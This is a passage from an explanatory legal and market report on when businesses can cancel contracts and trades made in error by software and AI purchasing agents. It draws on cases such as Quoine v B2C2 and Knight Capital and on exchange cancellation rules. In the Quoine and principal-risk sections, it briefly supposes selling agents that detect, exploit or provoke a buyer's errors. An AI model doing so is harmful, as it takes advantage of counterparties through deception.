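Under the European Union's Remedies Directive, the wait is at least 10 calendar days, starting the day after the public body sends its decision electronically. For decisions sent by other means, the minimum is 15 days from sending or 10 from receipt. The UK's Procurement Act 2023, which has applied since February 2025, requires eight working days, starting with the day the body publishes its contract award notice. Scotland has its own rules, which are closer to the EU's.

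The two periods are nearly the same length in practice. If a public body took the step that triggers the period on Monday 7 December 2026, it could sign on Thursday 17 December under the UK Act and on Friday 18 December under the EU minimum. If a bidder starts a legal challenge in time, the public body must generally keep waiting until a court or review body allows it to sign.

A standstill is similar to a hold, but an ordinary hold lapses if nobody confirms it, whereas the public body can sign after a standstill if nobody objects. A standstill therefore protects only people who are paying attention. For this reason, the rules require the public body to tell bidders its decision and the reasons for it, so the people most likely to find a mistake know they have a few days to look for one. A pause for agents' purchases would also need to alert someone with a reason to check, such as the manager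 whose budget the agent is spending.

The rules requiring a pause of more than a week would not apply to a $15,000 server order, for which that delay would be far too long. They exclude purchases below certain thresholds and make exceptions for cases such as extreme urgency and many orders under existing framework agreements. Governments have in effect decided that the delay is justified only when a contract is large and hard to reverse. A company could set its agents' limits the same way, with no delay for printer paper and two days for a year's supply of servers.

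### How far purchasing agents already commit their companies

Companies let software place binding orders long before they had AI agents. A stock control program can send a purchase order by itself when stock falls below a set level. But the supplier, the price and usually the quantity come from rules or contracts that people have already approved, so the program has little to decide.

Pactum's agents have more freedom, because they negotiate the terms. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues described Walmart's first trial in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. The trial covered suppliers of goods and services that Walmart uses but does not sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. The agent reached a deal with 64% of the suppliers it approached, compared with a target of 20%, and saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. Some of the article's authors worked for Walmart, so this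 is the company's own account of a project it liked. These figures are also weak evidence of how many deals either side later wanted to undo.

The Walmart agent's negotiations with suppliers took 11 days on average, because the suppliers were people who could leave the chat to think about an offer. That gives a Walmart manager time to correct a wrong limit, if the agent checks the limit again before it agrees.

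A mistake in this kind of deal could also affect more than one purchase. If an agent agrees to the wrong price or payment period in an agreement that lasts a year, every order under it repeats the error. Cancelling the latest order would not correct the agreement, and even a corrected agreement would not by itself change the invoices that the company had already paid.

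## When does the law release a party from a deal its software made?

A buyer whose contract has no cancellation clause, and whose supplier refuses to cancel, must rely on the general law. The buyer can withdraw an offer that the supplier has not yet accepted. Once the supplier has accepted, the buyer can get out of the contract only if it made a kind of mistake the law recognises or has a statutory right to withdraw. Most of those statutory rights apply only to consumers.

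### How two programs make a contract

The buyer in the server order cannot escape the contract just because no person read the final terms. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, allows the two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed, as worded in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own statute, and the federal E-SIGN Act also accepts contracts made by electronic agents.

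An "electronic agent" here is any program that a person uses to start an action or answer a message without someone reviewing it. In 1999 this mostly meant ordering systems and websites. But the official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) say that AI might one day let such programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts free to interpret the definition with that in mind. The agents in the server order easily meet the definition.

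Section 14 removes only one objection to the contract. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the agents' messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance.

### Taking back an offer

For sales of goods between companies in different countries, the ordinary law is often the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), unless the companies exclude it. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2026) lists China, Germany and Singapore as parties to the convention, but not India. The US is also a party.

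Under Article 15, an offer takes effect when it reaches the other side. The sender can withdraw it, even if it is marked irrevocable, if the withdrawal arrives no later than the offer. This was useful when a phone call could overtake a letter. An electronic offer usually arrives within a second, so the sender has almost no time to withdraw it.

Under Article 16, the sender can still revoke an offer that has arrived, if the revocation reaches the other side before it sends an acceptance. Suppose the buyer's agent offers a German supplier $15,000 at 9:00:00 and the supplier's agent accepts at 9:00:02. The manager had two seconds to revoke. If the supplier's staff had left the offer unanswered until noon, the manager could have revoked it at 11:00, with two exceptions:

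- The offer indicates that it is irrevocable, for example by stating a fixed time for acceptance. An agent might add "open until Friday" to sound businesslike, although nobody at the company had decided to give up the right to revoke.
- The supplier reasonably relied on the offer as irrevocable and acted on it, for example by engaging the subcontractor before accepting.

If the buyer's agent accepts the supplier's last offer, the buyer can take back the acceptance only if the withdrawal reaches the supplier no later than the acceptance does.

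The rules for sales within the US are similar. A buyer can generally revoke an offer until the seller accepts, but a merchant's signed promise to keep an offer open is binding for up to three months, even if the other side paid nothing for it.

A company can avoid most of these problems by having its agent state that nothing is binding until a named manager confirms. Under the CISG, a proposal is an offer only if it shows an intention to be bound if accepted, so the company would have no offer to revoke. The supplier would have no duty to hold the servers for the buyer before the manager confirmed, unless the two had also agreed to that.

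### Errors under section 10

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has two specific rules for changes and errors in electronic messages, and leaves everything else to the general law of mistake.

The first rule applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to catch errors. Under West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, if one party follows the procedure and the other does not, but would have caught the error by doing so, the first party can avoid the erroneous message, or treat it as having no effect. Suppose the supplier has agreed to send back a summary of every large order and wait for confirmation. A fault turns an order for 10 servers into one for 100, and the supplier ships them without sending the summary. The buyer can avoid the order for 100.

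A company could use this rule for some of its agent's errors, but probably not for the server order. The $15,000 in the message was the amount the agent had agreed to pay. The error was in the spending limit, not in the message.

The second rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's software, but only if several conditions are all met. The table shows how these apply to a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 when ordering a laptop from a website, and to the company in the server order.

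| Condition | The shopper who typed 11 | The company in the server order |
|---|---|---|
| An individual takes part in the automated transaction | Yes | No, an agent dealt with an agent |
| The individual made the error while dealing with the other side's electronic agent | Yes | No, the manager set the wrong limit in the company's own system |
| The other side's agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error | Only if the site had no page for checking the order | Doubtful after days of negotiation |
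| On learning of the error, the individual promptly tells the other side about it and that they did not intend to be bound | The shopper can do this | The company can do this |
| The individual takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if told to | The shopper can do this | The company can do this |
| The individual has not used the goods or benefited from them | True if the extra laptops stay in their boxes | True if nobody has installed the servers |

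The third condition gives websites a reason to show a confirmation page, since the rule no longer applies to a seller that offers one. The parties cannot remove the rule by contract.

The official comments confirm that the rule covers only errors by individuals. They treat an error by an electronic agent as a system error, which falls under the first rule or the general law of mistake. The rule on individuals' errors therefore does not help the shopper in the earlier example, whose agent paid $900 for a laptop despite a $500 limit. It probably would not help even if the shopper had caused the problem by typing $5,000 into the agent's settings, because the shopper would have made that error in dealing with their own agent, not the seller's.

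The general law of mistake is more flexible. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, a court can release a party that was mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal if the mistake makes the deal materially worse for that party and the party did not bear the risk of it. The party must also show that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

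In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a car dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The California Supreme Court released the dealer even though the buyer did not know about the error, because it thought enforcing a price so far below the intended one would be unconscionable.

The server order would probably fail this test too. The supplier had no reason to know that the manager meant to set a lower limit, and a court is unlikely to find it unconscionable that a company paid an ordinary price for servers it can use.

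### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known case about a mistake between two trading programs comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to post many of the prices on it. B2C2 was a trading firm whose software bought and sold on the exchange without human involvement. On 19 April 2017, several things went wrong in sequence:

1. Quoine's staff had failed to update some of its systems after a change, so its pricing program could not get market data and stopped posting new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The exchange soon had very few orders left.
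2. The exchange's software calculated that some customers who traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. The best price available came from B2C2. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, for use when the software had too little data to calculate a normal one.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of around 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. When Quoine's chief technology officer saw the trades the next day, Quoine reversed them in its own records without asking B2C2, taking back the bitcoin and returning the ether.

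Quoine was technically able to reverse the trades because it kept both sides' accounts, but its own terms described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 sued. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a central part of Quoine's defence was that the trades were void or voidable for unilateral mistake. This doctrine can release a party that made a serious mistake if the other party knew about it or, in some circumstances, should have known.

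Singapore's courts had applied the doctrine to people without much difficulty. In a 2005 case, an online shop listed a S$3,854 printer for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606. The court held the contracts void because the buyers knew the price was wrong. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when its software sold the ether, and the software could not know anything.

The majority of four judges therefore looked at the programmer's knowledge. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* summarises the question as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer thought while writing the software, but the majority extended the period to when the contract was formed. *Algorithmic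 Contracts* explains that a trader who notices a possible mistake while the software is running, and leaves it on to profit, can therefore also lose the contract.

B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price as a precaution, and the majority found that the programmer had not had such a mistake in mind. It also doubted that the customers had made the kind of mistake the law requires. They were wrong about how the exchange would work, but their orders were to buy at the best available price, and they bought at that price.

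Quoine therefore lost, and Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) confirms that the majority held Quoine liable for reversing the trades unilaterally. The Court of Appeal affirmed the decision only in part, because it overturned the trial judge's separate finding that Quoine had breached a trust. The courts left the amount of damages for a later stage.

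The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have set the trades aside. Mance thought it was enough that a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong, regardless of when anyone would have noticed. Since no person took part in the trades, Mance saw little sense in asking what someone had been thinking months earlier.

The majority's approach protects other traders, who need to know that completed trades will stand. It also gives firms a reason not to monitor their software, because staff who don't notice an error can't knowingly exploit it. Mance's approach removes that incentive, but traders then have to guess how far a price must be from the market rate before a court calls the error obvious. A court could easily decide this for a price 250 times the market rate, but not for one 50% above it.

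The majority's test would also be harder to apply to an AI agent. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same result), and a person had typed in the number 10. Nobody chooses the individual prices a language model proposes in a negotiation. If the supplier's agent detected and exploited the buyer's error on its own, the person who set up the agent might truthfully deny having thought of this. The trial judge had left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

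### UNCITRAL's model law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the United Nations General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. Like the US Act, the Model Law provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's action to whoever the parties have agreed on or, without an agreement, to the person who uses the system to take that action. An unexpected outcome does not change this.

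Article 8 then limits the consequences. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if both of these are true:

- The party that used the system "could not reasonably have expected the action".
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

According to the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the model law, the first condition is objective, so the user's actual expectations do not matter. Relevant factors include the type of transaction and the parties' past practice. The second condition requires either actual knowledge or knowledge that a reasonable person in the same position ought to have had, so it is closer to Mance's test than to the majority's.

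If both conditions are met, the user can deny that there is a contract or that it includes a particular term. Article 8 has no rule for goods that have already arrived, whereas section 10 of the US Act requires the individual to return them or follow the seller's instructions.

Article 8 might have changed the result in *Quoine*. The customers could hardly have expected the exchange to buy ether for them at 250 times the market rate, and a reasonable trader in B2C2's position would probably have realised this. But the article does not apply if the parties have agreed otherwise, and B2C2 could have argued that the exchange's rule against reversing filled orders was such an agreement.

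The rules differ most when the price is obviously wrong. Suppose the buyer's agent had misplaced a decimal point and offered to pay $150,000 for the $15,000 servers. The supplier's agent accepted at once, and no one at the supplier looked at the order until the next morning.

| Rule | Can the buyer get out of the $150,000 order? |
|---|---|
| US Act, section 10, rule for individuals | No, because the agent made the error |
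| US law of mistake | Probably, because the supplier had reason to know or because enforcing the price would be unconscionable |
| *Quoine*, majority | Probably not, unless the supplier's staff noticed before the acceptance or had set up their agent to exploit such errors |
| *Quoine*, Mance's dissent | Probably, because the error would be obvious to a reasonable person |
| UNCITRAL model law, Article 8 | Probably, unless the parties had agreed otherwise |

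The law would probably not release the company from the actual $15,000 order under any of the five. It had given its agent a $20,000 limit, so it could reasonably have expected the agent to spend $15,000, and the price would not have surprised the supplier.

Article 8 is also optional. The states that drafted the model law were divided over whether it was needed, because existing rules on mistake might be enough and a special rule could interfere with them. They put it in square brackets so that each state could choose whether to adopt it.

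No state is known to have enacted the model law, and UNCITRAL's status table of 1 September 2026 has no column for it yet. UNCITRAL's model laws sometimes spread slowly but widely, and more than 90 states have enacted its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth has drafted a law to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one.

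Companies can put similar rules in their contracts without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose for the European Law Institute, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The Institute had not yet approved the draft of 28 May.

### Should the principal bear the risk of its agent's errors?

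UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated systems produce. The main reason is that the buyer controls how its agent is set up, while the supplier sees only the agent's messages. If a buyer could cancel whenever its agent departed from its instructions, a careful supplier would have to ask a person to confirm every order, and both companies would lose much of the speed they wanted from agents.

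Courts reached this result long before modern AI. In 1972, a US appeals court held State Farm to an insurance policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated with effect from before the driver's accident. The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning in an August 2026 decision on computer access law. It held, on the evidence before it, that when a person directs Perplexity's shopping agent to Amazon's website, the person is the one accessing Amazon's systems, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

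Lawyers disagree more about the legal basis for this result. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard US summary of agency law, treats an AI agent as a tool of the person who uses it. In law, an agent must be a person who agrees to act for a principal, owes the principal loyalty and can be liable for losses. Software can do none of this. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, agrees with this part of DeMott's argument.

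DeMott nevertheless sees some use for apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a principal is bound if its own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. If the buyer had sent a human negotiator with a $20,000 limit and then lowered the limit without telling the supplier, the buyer would normally still be bound by a deal at $15,000.

Mik considers the doctrine redundant if the software is only a tool, since the user is then liable anyway. Mik also doubts that it fits, because it requires the outsider to see a principal and a separate agent. A customer who talks to a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks they are dealing with Amazon. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's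 website and ordered the airline to pay. An outsider's belief is even harder to establish when software also represented the outsider.

For an ordinary order, both routes lead to the same place. They could diverge in two situations:

- **The order is absurd.** No reasonable supplier would believe that a buyer had authorised $150,000 for $15,000 servers, so the buyer would not be bound through apparent authority. If the agent is a tool, the buyer has to prove a mistake instead.
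- **The supplier's agent notices the error.** Agency law normally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows about the job. If this applied to software, the supplier could not hide behind staff who saw nothing. Mik urges caution, because knowledge in the weights of a neural network is hard to extract and may not be knowledge at all. But many agents also keep written logs of their work, and a log entry noting that the buyer had probably misplaced a decimal point would be much easier to use as evidence.

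There are also good arguments against leaving all the risk with the principal. Many companies use agents built and run by someone else, and UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that these companies may have little control over the programming. They may be unable to predict an error or explain it afterwards. They might have a claim against the software company, but their contract with it may limit that claim.

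In some cases, the other side is better placed to catch the error. A supplier knows what its servers normally sell for and can easily have its system flag an offer at ten times that price. If it could always keep the money, it would have a reason to build selling agents that look for buyers' errors or even provoke them. In the worst cases, where the supplier obtained the contract by deceiving the buyer's agent, existing law usually lets the buyer escape it.

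The most sensible default is probably for the principal to bear the risk of its agent's errors, except those the other side knew about or should have noticed. Article 8 and the US law of mistake provide roughly this. The rule gives both companies a reason to check orders, and each has to look only for the errors it can see. But the exception doesn't cover most of the mistakes a working agent is likely to make, such as buying the wrong model or too many units, because those orders look normal to the seller.

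### Rights to withdraw without a mistake

A right to withdraw without giving a reason avoids these arguments about knowledge. The broadest example is in the EU, where consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days "for any reason", according to the *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations.

Suppose the shopper with the $900 laptop lived in France and had set a limit of €500. The agent paid €900 for a laptop that arrived on 1 December. The shopper could withdraw until the end of 15 December without mentioning the agent. The seller would have to refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of hearing from the shopper, though it could wait until it had the laptop back or proof that the shopper had sent it. The shopper would usually pay the return postage, and would also owe the seller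 for any loss in value caused by using the laptop more than needed to check it. In the US, the same shopper might have no remedy except the seller's returns policy.

If the seller fails to tell the consumer about this right, the period grows by up to 12 months. But the right has many exceptions, including goods made to the customer's specifications, food that spoils quickly, and hotel rooms and event tickets for specific dates. It also mostly excludes passenger transport. The 14-day right would therefore usually cover shoes that an agent bought by mistake, but it might not cover a trip.

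Since 19 June 2026, a seller that makes contracts through a website or app has also had to provide an online withdrawal function. It works in three steps:

1. The consumer selects a button or link labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear. The seller must keep it easy to find throughout the withdrawal period.
2. The consumer gives or confirms their name, the contract and a way to receive a reply, and then selects a second button to confirm the withdrawal.
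3. The seller promptly sends an acknowledgement that the consumer can keep, with the contents of the withdrawal and the date and time of its submission.

This settles whether and when the seller received the cancellation, which purchase order messages often leave unclear. The seller cannot reject a valid withdrawal. But the rules describe buttons for people and do not define a standard message that a shopper's agent could send to any seller.

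The European Commission wants to make clear that shoppers who use agents keep these rights. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal of 11 November on business practices towards consumers, would regulate companies that offer consumers software that can make contracts for them. According to Legal 500, Article 26 would require consumers to choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a price threshold, or none. Whatever they chose, the agent would have to ask for confirmation if its provider was being paid to suggest the deal. The recitals, which explain the proposal, state that using an agent does not waive consumer rights, even if the consumer has chosen not to confirm any contracts.

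The proposal is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and a separate directive in the package would amend the law containing the 14-day right. The new rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

US law gives buyers no general right to return online purchases. A federal three-day cooling-off rule covers some sales made at a buyer's home or at temporary locations, but not sales made entirely online. For air tickets booked at least seven days before departure, the airline must either hold the reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours without a penalty.

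The airline can satisfy the rule with either a hold or a cancellation window. The hold is safer for an agent's principal, because a mistaken booking that nobody notices lapses instead of becoming final. An agent's runtime would need a record of which option the airline offers and who sold the ticket, because the rule applies to airlines and not to online travel agencies, though some agencies offer something similar.

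### Why most business buyers have no such right

The air ticket rule also covers people travelling for work, but this is unusual. The EU's 14-day right belongs only to consumers, meaning people who buy for purposes outside their trade or profession. A company that bought the €900 laptop from the same website would not have that right.

Lawmakers give consumers this right mainly because consumers cannot inspect goods before buying online and have little power to negotiate the terms. Lawmakers assume that a business can judge what it is buying, bargain for a right to cancel if it wants one, and absorb an occasional bad purchase. A supplier may also need firm orders from businesses to plan its production, and a buyer with a free right to withdraw could abandon an order whenever prices fell.

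These assumptions fit Walmart better than they fit a plumber who buys one laptop for the office. The plumber knows no more about laptops than a consumer does and has no more chance of changing the website's terms. But a rule based on actual knowledge or bargaining power would require the seller to investigate each customer. The seller can usually identify a business purchase from a company name or tax number.

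Agents weaken the assumption that a business buyer has judged the purchase for itself, because the person responsible may not see an order until it is binding. But they leave intact the assumption that the business could have arranged a way to cancel, since a company can restrict its agent to suppliers that accept cancellations or negotiate a termination clause like those in US government contracts.

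## What happens when exchanges cancel mistaken automated trades?

US stock exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades through a procedure called "clearly erroneous" review. If a broker's software buys shares at an absurd price, the broker can ask the exchange to cancel the trade, and usually gets an answer within half an hour. The seller does not have to agree, and nobody has to prove what either side's programmer was thinking. The review is very fast because the exchange mainly looks at how far the price was from the market price, but it helps only with badly mispriced trades.

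### Who can ask, and when

Exchanges used to have different policies on cancelling trades, according to The Trade, but their rules are now nearly identical. The details below come from Nasdaq's Rule 11890, as Nasdaq (2025) proposed to reword it to cover overnight trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved an amended version in April 2026. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) lists the protections against clearly erroneous trades among what would not change.

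1. A member of the exchange, normally a broker, sends Nasdaq a written complaint within 30 minutes of the trade. An investor who is not a member has to go through its broker.
2. Nasdaq notifies the other side, generally within 30 minutes. It can also ask both sides for information, which they have 30 minutes to provide.
3. A Nasdaq official compares the price with a reference price, usually that of the last sale on any exchange before the disputed trade.
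4. The official decides, generally within 30 minutes of the complaint and at the latest before regular trading starts the next day. If the trade was clearly erroneous, the official declares it "null and void".

Once Nasdaq has notified the other side of the trade, a broker cannot withdraw its complaint on its own. Otherwise it could complain, watch the price for 20 minutes, and keep the trade if it had become profitable. A broker also pays $250 for each unsuccessful complaint after its second in a month, under the version of the rule that Nasdaq (2022) filed.

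The table shows how far the price must be from the reference price. The middle column applies only to the few securities that regular-hours price bands (explained below) do not cover.

| Reference price or event | Regular hours, 9:30 to 16:00 | Early, late and overnight trading |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| Complaints about 5 to 19 stocks that traded within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
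| Complaints about 20 or more stocks that traded within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a fund's trading agent wants 2,000 shares at 18:00, when few people are trading. The last sale was at $40, but the cheapest shares now on offer cost $46, and the agent buys them. It pays $92,000, $12,000 more than at the last price. The 15% difference exceeds the 10% threshold, so the fund's broker can complain until 18:30. The official could still refuse, for example if good news about the company had just come out.

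If the agent had paid $43, the difference would be 7.5% and the trade would stand. If it had paid $53, the difference would be more than three times the threshold, and an official could choose to accept a complaint as late as 19:00.

The rule defines a clear error as an obvious error in any term of the trade, including the number of shares or the choice of stock. But an official applying the table can cancel a trade only if its price is far enough from the reference price. If the agent had bought 20,000 shares instead of 2,000, or shares in the wrong company, at a normal price, the fund would have to keep them or sell them again. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, also warns that asserting a mistake may not be enough. The server order would not qualify for cancellation under this price test either, because $15,000 was an ordinary price.

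### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Many firms' trading programs stopped, and there were no serious buyers for some orders to sell "at the market". Those orders traded instead at "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as a penny that dealers had posted only because they had to quote a price.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Over 20 minutes, more than 20,000 orders in over 300 securities traded at prices more than 60% away from their levels at 14:40. The exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel these trades after the market closed. Many other trades at badly depressed prices stood.

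The cutoff treated similar investors very differently. If a stock had been at $40 at 14:40, an investor who sold 1,000 shares at $15.90 got them back. For one who sold at $16.10, just inside the cutoff, the sale stood, and the investor lost $23,900 compared with the 14:40 price.

The cancellations could also hurt people who had made no mistake. Suppose a dealer bought 1,000 shares of this stock at $15 and sold them at $36 a few minutes later, for a profit of $21,000. The exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale. The dealer has now sold 1,000 shares it does not own. If it has to buy them at $39, it loses $3,000. The next time prices fall, the dealer may decide not to buy, which would make the fall worse.

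Many market participants complained to regulators that the exchanges had cancelled only trades beyond the 60% threshold and that the process was not transparent, according to the part of the official report reproduced in Misunderstood Finance (2010). Uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to trade, according to the same report. In September 2010, the SEC approved new rules that fixed the thresholds in advance and gave exchanges less discretion to depart from them. The threshold for an event involving 20 or more stocks became 30%.

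### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012, while these thresholds were in force. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened, orders meant for the new code activated an old, unused function on that server. The function kept sending orders to the exchanges because it no longer registered that they had been filled.

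Over about 45 minutes, Knight's software sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders. It traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This rollback activated the old function on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

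The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price, and let the rest stand. Knight needed $400 million from outside investors within days to survive, and merged with another firm the following year. The SEC also fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

The size of Knight's error probably reduced the relief it could get. According to the SEC's order, prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks in which Knight accounted for more than half the trading. If the error had affected only one $40 stock, the threshold for cancelling trades would have been 5%, and some of these trades might have qualified. Because so many stocks were involved, the threshold was 30%. Nasdaq's current rule also sets a higher threshold for events involving many stocks, on the grounds that the market may need "immediate finality" when very many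 trades are affected.

### Certainty or relief?

There is a reasonable case for cancelling more of Knight's trades. The firms on the other side gained from a software fault, and none of them had counted on that money. A large trading firm's collapse could also have hurt its customers and lenders, who had done nothing wrong.

But most of the other firms had traded at prices close to the market and could not have known that Knight's orders were mistakes. Many would have resold the shares or made other trades that depended on them, like the dealer in the 2010 example. Cancelling trades in hundreds of millions of shares would have passed part of the loss to these firms. Knight was also the only firm that could have prevented the error. Its systems had sent staff 97 e-mails referring to the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. If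 exchanges routinely cancelled such trades, trading firms would have less reason to test their software.

A fixed threshold is a compromise between these positions. A trader can usually tell that something is wrong when buying at 60% below the last price, but not at 2% below. The percentage therefore replaces the question of what the other side knew or should have known, which divided the judges in *Quoine v B2C2*. It will sometimes be wrong near the cutoff, but an official can apply it in minutes and traders can work it out beforehand.

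Cryptocurrency exchanges do not have to follow the stock exchanges' rules. Smith (2026) reports in *Kraken to Honor BTC/CAD Trades After 70% Price Dislocation* that bitcoin fell to C$24,250 on Kraken's Canadian dollar market in November, far below its price elsewhere, and that Kraken let the trades stand. A stock trade that far from the market price would have exceeded even the 60% cutoff used in 2010.

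### Price bands and trading pauses

Since 2013, US exchanges have prevented many of these trades instead of cancelling them. Under a system called limit up-limit down, each stock has a lower and an upper price limit during regular hours, based on its average price over the previous five minutes. Exchanges may not execute trades outside these limits. Nasdaq's systems change the price of an order that could trade outside them, or cancel the order (Nasdaq, 2025).

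If a stock stays at the edge of its price band for 15 seconds, the exchange where it is listed must pause trading, normally for five minutes. The pause gives a firm time to find and cancel a faulty order. If the price has moved for a good reason, the pause also gives other traders time to respond.

Suppose the fund's agent had tried to buy the $40 stock at 11:00 instead of 18:00, with a band of 10% on either side. The upper limit would have been $44, so the agent could not have paid $46. It could still have paid $43, and the fund would have had to accept the trade, because the exchanges changed their rules in 2022 so that regular-hours trades inside the band almost always stand.

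NYSE National, a smaller exchange, argued in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE National, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022) that price bands could offer better protection than cancellation because they prevent the bad trade. They also spare the other party from acting on a trade that is later cancelled. In their submission on overnight trading, the exchanges behind the LULD Plan state that the bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves and erroneous trades. These exchanges run the system, so their assessment is not independent, though they cite data from its trial period.

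Exchanges can still review a regular-hours trade in three situations:

- The bands do not cover the security, such as a warrant, or the trade took place in an opening auction.
- The bands were unavailable, a fault at the exchange let a trade through outside them, or the trade happened after a halt.
- The reference price was wrong, so the bands were in the wrong place.

The notice gives an example of a wrong reference price. A stock trades at $20, with a band from $18 to $22. A large buy order pushes it to $22 and triggers a pause, during which the buyer cancels the order. When trading resumes, the only quotes left are an offer to buy at $10 and an offer to sell at $90. The system takes the midpoint, $50, as the new reference price and sets a band from $45 to $55, so someone could now pay $50 for a $20 stock. The exchange can replace the $50 with $22, the limit that triggered the pause, and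 cancel trades too far above it.

Overnight trading will rely more on cancellation. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that several exchanges planned to open between 21:00 and 4:00 New York time, starting on Sunday 6 December 2026. The overnight price bands are wider and stay fixed all night. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), they are based on the official close and the last sale as of 19:45, and generally run from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If these prices were $40 and $42, the band would run from $32 to $50.40. Trading does not pause automatically, although the listing exchange can halt a stock for the rest of the night.

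The agent could therefore pay $46 at 2:00, and its broker would have until 2:30 to complain. Nasdaq plans to have staff on duty to handle complaints, but the fund's manager will probably be asleep. An owner that lets an agent trade overnight should have software that compares each price with the last sale and alerts the broker immediately.

### What ordinary commerce lacks

When Nasdaq cancels a trade, it comes closer than most businesses can to rolling back a deal between two organisations, partly because every member accepted the same rulebook before trading. The buyer and supplier in the server order have only their contract and the marketplace's terms, which may not cover cancellation.

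The exchanges also share one record of trades, the consolidated tape, and remove cancelled trades from it, whereas the server buyer and its supplier keep separate records. A Nasdaq official who works for neither side decides whether to cancel, so the seller cannot block a cancellation by refusing to answer. The official may be less neutral when Nasdaq's own systems caused the error, but the rule then requires Nasdaq to cancel any trade outside the bands.

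Cancelling a share trade is also easier because US share trades normally settle one business day after they are made, so the money and shares have not yet changed hands when the official decides. The server supplier, by contrast, might already be working on the order.

A marketplace for servers could copy much of this. It could set common rules, keep the official record of each order, appoint someone to decide disputes, and hold the buyer's payment for a day. The price test would be harder to copy. One share of a company is the same as another, and a popular stock may have traded a second ago, so the exchange has a good reference price and the seller can quickly sell the shares again. A server with extra memory fitted for one customer may have no comparable recent sale and no other buyer.

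## What do protocols for purchases by AI agents let a buyer cancel?

Online shops have no common rulebook like Nasdaq's, but several protocols now give agents and shops a standard way to deal with each other. Until an order is final, an agent can usually cancel it with one message. After that, the main retail protocols let the agent see that a shop has cancelled an order but give it no standard way to ask for a cancellation.

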